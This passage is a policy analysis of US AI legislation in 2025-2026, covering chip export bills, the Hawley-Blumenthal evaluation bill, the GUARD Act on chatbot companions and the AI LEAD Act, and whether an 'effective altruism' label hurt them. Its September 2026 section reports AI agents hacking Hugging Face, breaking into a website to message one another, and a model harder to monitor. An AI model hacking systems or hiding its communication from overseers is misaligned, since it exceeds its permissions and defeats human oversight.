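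On November 6 Banks reintroduced the measure as a separate bill. According to MeriTalk, Warren, Cotton, the Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, supported it. Two months after Nvidia's "doomer" statement, the measure had gone from two sponsors to five, including a member of each party's leadership. Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he saw "growing support" and complained that Nvidia was spending millions of dollars in Washington.

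### Why the measure failed in 2025

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were urging Congress to reject the act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met members of Congress in early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Lawmakers had dropped the measure by December 3, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a lobbying win for Nvidia.

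The label could have contributed to the measure's failure, but the timing makes it unlikely to be the main cause. Nvidia used the label in September, and the measure passed the Senate in October with more support than it had started with. It failed only after the White House lobbied against it and House and Senate negotiators began to settle the final text. The House version of the defense bill never included the measure, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* points out, so House negotiators could have insisted on leaving it out even if Nvidia had never mentioned doomers.

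Nvidia's lobbying budget was growing quickly. Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, found that the company spent $1.9 million on its own lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, about 55% of its $3.46 million for the year. These sums are modest for the world's most valuable company, and Huang's ability to get meetings with the president and members of Congress was probably worth more.

Opponents of Banks's measure also had serious arguments that did not involve EA, and these gave Republicans other reasons to oppose it. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. The administration worried that the measure would interfere with its plan to spread American technology abroad and with recent deals to sell chips to China. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) objected to the government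 telling companies whom to serve first. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* warned that the measure would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules.

Some potential supporters stayed quiet for commercial reasons. None of the leading AI companies took a formal public position on the GAIN AI Act, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei openly favored export controls. Chris MacKenzie told Transformer that AI companies did not want to speak out because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line" for chips. Someone who saw only the list of endorsements might have blamed the companies' absence on the measure's EA connections.

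The fight over the GAIN AI Act is good evidence that the label alone cannot defeat a popular national security measure, but weaker evidence of how it would affect a bill that openly addresses the fears about AI that opponents mock. The act did not mention loss of control or superintelligence, and its sponsors could answer any accusation of doomerism by talking about China. Banks defended it on Bannon's podcast as an "America First" amendment. A sponsor of the evaluation bill would find it harder to change the subject, since that bill requires the Energy Department to plan for superintelligence.

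### Chip limits in 2026

Opponents of the next chip bill relied more on party loyalty than on the EA label. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to hostile countries much as it reviews arms sales. The bill attracted little attention until January 15, when about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking it on X. Trump had formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China the day before.

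The influencers said that Democrats wanted to tie Trump's hands, and that "Never Trumpers" and former Biden officials were behind the bill. The activist Laura Loomer added "Democrat AI executives" such as Amodei to the list. Mast and all his cosponsors were Republicans. ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found repeated phrases across the posts, and the same typing error in two of them. It suggested there was a paid campaign but had no proof, and the influencers might have shared talking points without being paid. Sacks reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct".

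Six days after the posts began, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) had already described growing Republican opposition to chip sales to China. The influencers trying to persuade House Republicans mostly attacked the bill as Democratic. They seem to have thought this would work better than linking it to EA, although Loomer's reference to Amodei came close to making that link.

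In July 2026 Banks got his own version into the Senate's new defense bill, presenting it as support for the president's policy. According to his office's statement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would put Trump's existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips into law for 18 months and require a license for each sale of less advanced ones to countries of concern. His office also credits the GAIN AI Act with supplying the core principles of the administration's January rule on H200 exports. Banks has an interest in claiming this, but if he is right, the White House adopted part of a measure it had helped to defeat weeks earlier.

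By December 9, 2026, Congress was on track to pass the chip limits within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The House's final version of the defense bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other export control bills. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had first supported the measures the week before, as Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott then led a hearing at which lawmakers asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped divert advanced chips to China. According to The Business Times, bipartisan criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back the package.

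Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump were still calling the whole safety community doomers, and in September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Yet chip limits did better in 2026 than in 2025. Nvidia had lost much of its goodwill in Congress, and Banks had rewritten his proposal to fit Trump's policy. These two changes explain the different outcome better than any change in EA's reputation does.

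### The evaluation bill and the GUARD Act

Opponents of the evaluation bill do not appear to have used the label much in public. Reason based its case on cost and American dominance and did not mention EA. It portrayed Hawley as a habitual meddler who also wanted to keep minors away from AI companions, the main purpose of the GUARD Act, and to ban driverless vehicles to protect unionized truck drivers. Dean Ball and Coyle also objected to what the bill would do rather than to who was behind it. However, few people published detailed criticism of the bill, and a lobbyist who called it an EA project in a private meeting would have left no public record.

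One explanation for the silence is that the label is hard to apply convincingly to Hawley. In the Republican split that Woolf describes, his emphasis on workers and children puts him much closer to Bannon than to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Calling him an effective altruist would have sounded absurd to many Republicans. It might also have started a fight with populists whom the White House needed. According to Leicht, attacks on EA itself did not carry that risk.

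The other explanation is that opponents didn't need the label. The evaluation bill was sitting in committee, and companies gain little by attacking a bill that isn't advancing. The attacks on the chip measures fit this explanation. Nvidia used the doomer label within days of the GAIN AI Act appearing in a defense bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. The influencers ignored the AI OVERWATCH Act for four weeks and attacked it just before the committee vote.

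Banks's experience favors the second explanation. He is a loyal Trump supporter who defended his measure on Bannon's podcast. That made him nearly as unlikely an effective altruist as Hawley, but Nvidia still used the label against his measure. The comparison is imperfect because Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and Hawley is not known to have hosted one. Still, opponents of the evaluation bill could have pointed to the fellow in Blumenthal's office in 2023, or to the phrase in the bill that closely matches wording in a safety paper, and they probably would have if the bill had been close to a vote.

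Opponents have not accused the evaluation bill's supporters of ties to effective altruism (EA), but this is almost no evidence that the label is harmless. They may be silent because few people would believe the label when applied to Hawley, or because they have not needed it while the bill stays in committee. We could tell which if negotiators put the bill's testing program into must-pass legislation. If the label is not believable for Hawley, opponents would keep arguing about cost and delay. If they had not needed it before, they would start making accusations about EA money within days.

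The GUARD Act did advance, so the claim that opponents did not need the label is less convincing for that bill. A better explanation for any silence about effective altruism is that the bill's most visible supporters were parents whose children had been harmed, and a company that called them a front for billionaires would have looked cruel. Schachtel did write that EA groups use "safety" to mean child protection one moment and the suppression of inconvenient speech the next, but he was criticizing Humans First and did not mention the GUARD Act.

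## Why the evaluation bill has not had a vote

The evaluation bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since the day Hawley introduced it. Neither he nor Blumenthal sits on that committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, was negotiating a different frontier AI bill by September 2026, and both President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new regulation. These obstacles would probably have stopped the bill regardless of what people in Washington thought of effective altruism.

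### Fourteen months in committee

The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on September 29, 2025, according to the U.S. Senate text. In July 2026, Modern Action's tracking page, *Contact Congress about S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action. The committee has not marked up the bill, and there is no sign of a hearing.

Only one senator is known to have joined the two sponsors. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that the bill might now have enough influence behind it to be considered, because she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired a subcommittee. It also warned that the AI industry's opposition could still stop the bill. Blackburn remained the only cosponsor among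 the committee's 28 members, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

The shortage of cosponsors is better evidence that the AI safety label is toxic than the lack of a vote. A senator can cosponsor a bill without the chair's permission or floor time, so Cruz's priorities and the crowded calendar don't directly explain why so few did. Banks's chip measure went from two sponsors to five in about two months. But senators also ignore bills because no constituent has asked about them or because they expect them to fail, and Hawley and Blumenthal may not have tried hard to recruit anyone. Indifference therefore explains the shortage about as well as the claim that the label makes sponsors scarcer.

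### September 2026

While most of Congress was away, several alarming incidents became public involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running code or using websites. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On September 4, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. The company had just released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its earlier models.

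Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan called for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking Speaker Johnson to schedule them. A congressional aide told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was not due back until September 14. House leaders had returned briefly to pass a funding bill and then cut two weeks from the schedule so members could campaign.

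Pressure grew over the next week, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks. Schiff, a California Democrat, asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He said he had been hearing about the threat to humankind for years but wasn't sure that everyone in Congress had.

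Trump responded to the warnings on September 14 by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

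Johnson told reporters the next day that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The evaluation bill contains no moratorium, so his argument about China does not apply to it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's letter asking congressional leaders for a vote became public that same day. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote, as Solender reported. Hawley made a milder case to Roll Call, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

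Senate leaders did not take up the request. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he saw no solution that was ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead, with Congress perhaps writing some of the industry's rules into law later.

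John Kennedy of Louisiana thought only a very small measure could pass. He planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

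### The talks on a duty of care

The senators best placed to pass an AI bill were working on one of their own. Cruz was negotiating it with the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

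The draft would have given AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary might have gained the power to demand proof that companies were taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could have gone to federal court to challenge a government decision to block its model.

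According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would control the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges". He had described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, a narrower subject than loss of control.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as replacing state laws with a federal standard that was too weak. By September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was describing difficulties ahead.

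On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Ten days later Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, still judged the bill far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through their own bill.

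These talks are evidence against the strongest version of the charge that the AI safety brand is toxic to party leaders. If the subject itself repelled them, the majority leader probably would not have spent September discussing a federal power to block dangerous AI models. The public disputes were about who should run the tests and what would happen to state laws. Nobody is reported to have complained that the ideas came from effective altruists, though a senator might have done so in private.

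### Hawley's hearing

Hawley could not make the Commerce Committee hold a hearing, so on September 30 he held one on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. The subcommittee's other responsibilities include disaster management and the census.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), three of the five witnesses ran organizations at the center of the safety community. Chris Painter is president of METR, a testing group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI might develop. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, whose paper on scheming shares a phrase with the evaluation bill. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos.

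The chair of a Senate subcommittee normally chooses most of the witnesses, though the minority party usually picks at least one. Hawley therefore almost certainly invited some of the safety researchers himself, about two weeks after the president had called their main fear a hoax. This is the best evidence so far against the distance form of the charge, which is that politicians will use the safety community's ideas but avoid its people. It isn't evidence about who advised Hawley when he wrote the bill a year earlier, or about less independent Republicans.

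Hobbhahn recommended requiring evaluators to work inside AI companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. That would close the gap in the evaluation bill that the MIRI author had found regarding internal use. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning so that investigators could work out what the agents had done and why.

The other Republicans on the panel were mostly closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "to destroy our way of life" and that America had to remain competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but put innovation first. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies report incidents. Blumenthal urged support for the evaluation bill, while Hawley promoted a new proposal on liability for hacking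 by AI agents.

### The bills on offer by December

Over the next two months lawmakers proposed much stricter rules than Hawley and Blumenthal had. Cantwell published a framework on October 7 that called for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits. It lists loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments" among the risks to address, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her position had hardened since earlier in 2026, when she cosponsored a Republican colleague's bill for voluntary testing standards.

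On November 19, Democratic representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy said companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". Beyer said the sponsors, including Maloy, were still seeking input "from experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

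A discussion draft followed within two weeks. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Officials could limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which might in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. But most of the rules would not take effect for 18 months.

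Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte.

The table compares these three proposals with the evaluation bill and the stalled Senate draft.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Could the government block a release? | State laws |
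|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bill | Hawley, Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | No | Left in place |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Thune, Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), in talks | In dispute | Yes, with a right to go to court | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | Yes | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Yes, through licensing | Stronger ones survive |
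| SAFE AI Act, draft | Jacobs, Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Stronger ones survive |

The evaluation bill is now the mildest of the five proposals. Hashim and colleagues count "three serious frontier AI bills on the table" and do not include the evaluation bill among them. The newer bills share its central idea of mandatory outside testing but would put the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than the Energy Department. In December 2026, a senator who wanted federal testing therefore had less reason to push for the evaluation bill than a year earlier.

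### How little a stalled bill can prove

Members of Congress introduced about 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024 and enacted 274 laws, a little under 2%. That figure somewhat understates how many bills become law, because leaders often fold small bills into larger ones. The bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in those years did not become law either, though Thune was about to become majority leader.

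AI bills have done no better lately. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of them across the two chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Suppose that 98 in 100 bills like the evaluation bill would die if the safety label did no harm, and 99 in 100 would die if the label were toxic. The likelihood ratio for one dead bill is

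0.99 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.01

Someone who started out 50% confident that the label was toxic would move to about 50.3%. Even if a toxic label stopped every bill, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, and the probability to 50.5%. Doubling the odds would take nearly 70 independent failures at the original ratio, and bills that fail in the same Congress aren't independent, because they face the same leaders and president.

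Passage would have been much more informative. On the same assumptions, 2 in 100 bills pass without a toxic label and 1 in 100 pass with one, so a single passage would halve the odds that the label is toxic, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%.

The bill had sponsors from both parties, and its subject dominated the news in September 2026, so it may have had a better chance than an ordinary bill. Perhaps only 80 in 100 bills with those advantages would die without a toxic label. The largest possible likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which would raise someone's confidence that the label is toxic from 50% to about 56%. That increase is small, and it assumes that a toxic label would be fatal every time. The particular obstacles this bill met are therefore better evidence than the fact that it stalled.

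### A committee with other plans

Committee control is the simplest explanation. The sponsors had only one ally on the Commerce Committee. The GUARD Act, by contrast, went to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sit, and cleared it. Cruz had an AI markup scheduled before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

Cruz's stated reason for the later delay does not fit the evaluation bill very well. He told reporters that any AI markup depended on whether "we get bipartisan agreement", but the evaluation bill had sponsors from both parties from the start. He presumably meant agreement with the committee's Democrats on a bill that could win 60 votes, but he could have sought that agreement on Hawley's text and instead chose to write another.

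The choice of department may have made this more likely. The Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which already has AI safety researchers. Hawley's bill would build up a rival program in the Energy Department, which answers mainly to a different committee. Chairs seldom like to move authority outside their committee's jurisdiction. Trahan publicly argued that the Commerce Department would keep AI safety in the open "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Her argument also counts against classified testing in the Energy Department, though she was promoting her own bill when she made it.

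Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee. But the evaluation bill will expire on January 3, and Hawley will be in the minority if he reintroduces it. Progress under a Democratic chair would also be weak evidence of whether the label still puts off Republican leaders.

### A president who preferred his own tests

The White House has opposed the bill since it was introduced, making a vote less attractive to Republican leaders, but the reasons for its opposition have changed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that for months the administration dismissed AI's national security risks and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

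By autumn the administration was building a testing system without Congress. At a closed meeting on September 29, AI executives signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding". The next month the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December the force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law like Schiff's would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

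Trump evidently could accept safety tests that he controlled. He objected to Congress imposing them, and he might have objected whatever the reputation of the people who proposed them. A statute would bind his successors and could limit his own freedom to make exceptions for favored companies. It would also give officials and courts duties that he could not cancel on his own. Republican leaders had little reason to spend scarce floor time on a bill that Trump said was unnecessary.

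### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has divided people who otherwise want the same safety rules. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported objections from industry, civil society and labor groups.

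Safety groups were among the opponents. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and his group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it over preemption, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

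Obernolte and Trahan, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version still included three years of preemption. Trahan's December revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and no Republican has formally joined it, although she says she is still talking to Obernolte. The revision may have made other changes that Republicans disliked, but the loss of all three Republican sponsors suggests that preemption was an important reason they supported the bill.

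The evaluation bill avoids this fight because it does not touch state laws, but it therefore offers nothing to Republicans and companies whose main goal is a single national standard. Cruz said that any federal standard would have to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". From his point of view, Hawley's bill would add a federal duty and leave that patchwork in place. He would probably have had little reason to advance it even if its references to superintelligence had not troubled him.

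### Lobbying and the calendar

There is little evidence that AI companies slowed the bill, though they had the means and motive to do so. OpenAI said after Hawley's hearing that it had held dozens of meetings on AI safety legislation in recent weeks with members of both parties. The company said it wanted federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify.

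Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, a company with strong ties to the safety community was pulling Congress away from the stricter bills, which could hurt a safety bill's chances whatever the reputation of the AI safety label. But Anthropic's draft only surfaced in October 2026, more than a year after the evaluation bill went to committee, and no company is known to have campaigned against that bill as Nvidia did against the GAIN AI Act.

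The calendar explains fairly well why the bill did not get a vote in the autumn of 2026. In early September Irwin counted about eight remaining weeks of Senate business and six in the House. Only three of the Senate's weeks fell before the midterms, and members also had to deal with a large budget bill and the war with Iran. She expected the annual defense bill to take up most of the lame-duck session.

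The crowded autumn calendar can't explain the eleven months before it, when the committee had plenty of time but didn't work on the bill. Even in the autumn, Congress found time for AI measures that voters were demanding or that leaders had agreed on, and the evaluation bill had neither kind of support. In mid-September the House passed a bill on whether data centers should pay the full cost of the new power they need, an issue voters were complaining about to members. Congress also made room in the defense bill for limits on chip exports.

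### What is left for stigma to explain

The other obstacles would exist even if the safety community had a spotless reputation. Cruz would still chair the committee and want preemption, and the president would still prefer to keep control of testing. Stigma could have hurt the bill further by discouraging cosponsors or giving leaders an easy excuse, but the other obstacles are enough to explain why it has not had a vote.

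Trump's "hoax" post is the evidence most easily mistaken for stigma. He ridiculed the safety community's central fear just as Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote, and any Republican who joined them would have had to contradict him. But he was targeting industry leaders who were asking for regulation, and he compared their warnings to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. Calling a claim false is different from rejecting it because of who makes it, and Trump had economic reasons to call their claim false, since he was counting on AI and data centers to drive growth.

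The administration's different responses to two warnings are more revealing. In the spring it took the banks' warning about Mythos seriously, and in September it dismissed AI researchers and executives who warned of something worse. The difference could mean that who gave the warning mattered, as the unbranded reading predicts. But the banks were asking for help against hackers, while many of the September warnings came with calls to slow down an industry that the president wanted to speed up. The comparison would be fairer if the banks had also asked for a slowdown, but they did not.

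## The chatbot and liability bills, and why one cleared committee

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026, six months after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. Their evaluation bill, introduced a month before the GUARD Act, has never had a markup. The two bills differ in too many ways for their outcomes to show that senators will protect children from chatbots but want nothing to do with the safety community's fears. Another Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, has also stalled, although it deals with ordinary product liability.

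### What the GUARD Act would do

The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions. The committee replaced the bill's entire text, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains both versions. The new version defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. To meet the definition, the chatbot must also show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity".

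The definition clearly covers an app that plays a teenager's girlfriend, but it is less clear whether it covers ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used. The original definition depended on what a chatbot was designed to encourage, while the new one depends on how it behaves. If a 15-year-old told ChatGPT about a breakup every night and it answered warmly, OpenAI might have to treat ChatGPT as a companion and block the child from using it.

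When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts and reopen each one only after establishing that its user was an adult. They could rely on government identification, a credit card account, or age information held by an app store or a phone's operating system, but asking for a birth date would not be enough. They would have to repeat the check periodically and could not sell or share the data. The original bill required accounts and age checks for every chatbot, but the committee limited both requirements to companion chatbots.

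The disclosure rules still apply to all chatbots open to the public. A chatbot would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and it could not claim to be human or pose as a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The committee dropped a requirement to repeat the AI notice every 30 minutes.

The bill also creates two crimes. One is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack other people. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 per offense but no prison term. Breaking the rules on age checks, disclosure or companions carries a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. The original maximum was $100,000, which The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors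 from interacting with AI* reported after the markup.

It is unclear from the text whether each child counts as a separate violation. If so, a company that let 10,000 minors use its companions could owe up to $2.5 billion, nearly seven years of the evaluation bill's minimum daily fine.

### Parents and endorsements

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill at a press conference on October 28, 2025, attended by parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots. Some of the parents also watched the markup, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Blumenthal thanked several by name, including Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after spending hours a day with a chatbot that told him to "come home" in their last conversation.

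The bill had 20 sponsors, seven Republicans and 13 Democrats, by the time the committee formally sent it to the full Senate on May 11. The Republicans included Tom Cotton, a member of the party's leadership, and Katie Britt of Alabama.

The bill's outside supporters came mostly from campaigns against sexual exploitation. *Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists 66 supporters as of November 19, 2025, all but one of them organizations. Many work against sex trafficking, and others are religious or conservative groups, such as the Family Research Council and Heritage Action. The list also includes the National District Attorneys Association and the Jed Foundation, which works to prevent youth suicide. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, endorsed the bill on the day of the markup.

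Only the Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser's group, clearly belongs to the safety community. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode AI are not on the November list, though they may have endorsed the bill later. Hawley's office quoted no outside group when it announced the evaluation bill, but less than two months later it listed one that warns about existential threats. Still, the Alliance is the second-to-last name on a three-page list, where few of his colleagues would have noticed it. The bill would almost certainly have cleared committee without the Alliance's support.

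### Free speech and parental choice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned three days before the vote that the bill would cut teenagers off from useful tools. It predicted that companies facing heavy fines and an unclear law "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely, according to The Record. EFF also argued that the bill could force companies to collect sensitive identity data even for customer-service bots and search assistants.

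The amended text addresses part of this. A homework helper needs no age check unless it behaves like a companion, and the bill exempts chatbots limited to a narrow subject, which should include most customer-service bots. EFF's prediction about overcorrection is harder to dismiss, because the definition of a companion is vague enough that a cautious company might well bar minors from a general-purpose chatbot.

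Nazzaro reported that Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, objected that the original bill required every American to prove their age before talking to a chatbot. The amendment limits that requirement to people who want a companion chatbot, but adults who want one would still have to give up their anonymity to at least one company.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the amended bill would not let a parent consent to a child's use of a companion, even if the child is 17. ITIF also expects the ban to fail in court because the ban restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against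 documented harms instead of age verification and blanket bans, which she considers failed ideas from social media policy.

"We are going to hear a lot about the First Amendment," Senator Richard Blumenthal told the markup, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from his office. He attributed such constitutional objections to the companies' "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and urged colleagues to listen to the parents. This appeal may persuade senators, but it does not answer the legal objection, which civil liberties groups raise for their own reasons.

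A better reply for the sponsors is that in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. That ruling should help the GUARD Act's provisions on sexual content. It is less helpful to the companion ban, because most of what a companion tells a teenager is lawful for a teenager to hear. The committee added a clause that would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part.

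### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause, much as they can sue the maker of a faulty car. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced it with Hawley on September 29, 2025, and they announced it the next day.

The bill classifies AI systems as products and gives people four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. The person suing would have to show that the problem probably caused the harm. If a chatbot had coached a child toward self-harm, for example, the parents could argue that the company should have designed it to end such conversations. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, notes that when the user is under 18, the bill makes it harder for a company to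 defend itself by arguing that the danger was obvious.

State attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could also sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. A business that uses someone else's system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. People would have four years to sue, and could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, warns that allowing suits over earlier harm raises questions of fairness and due process.

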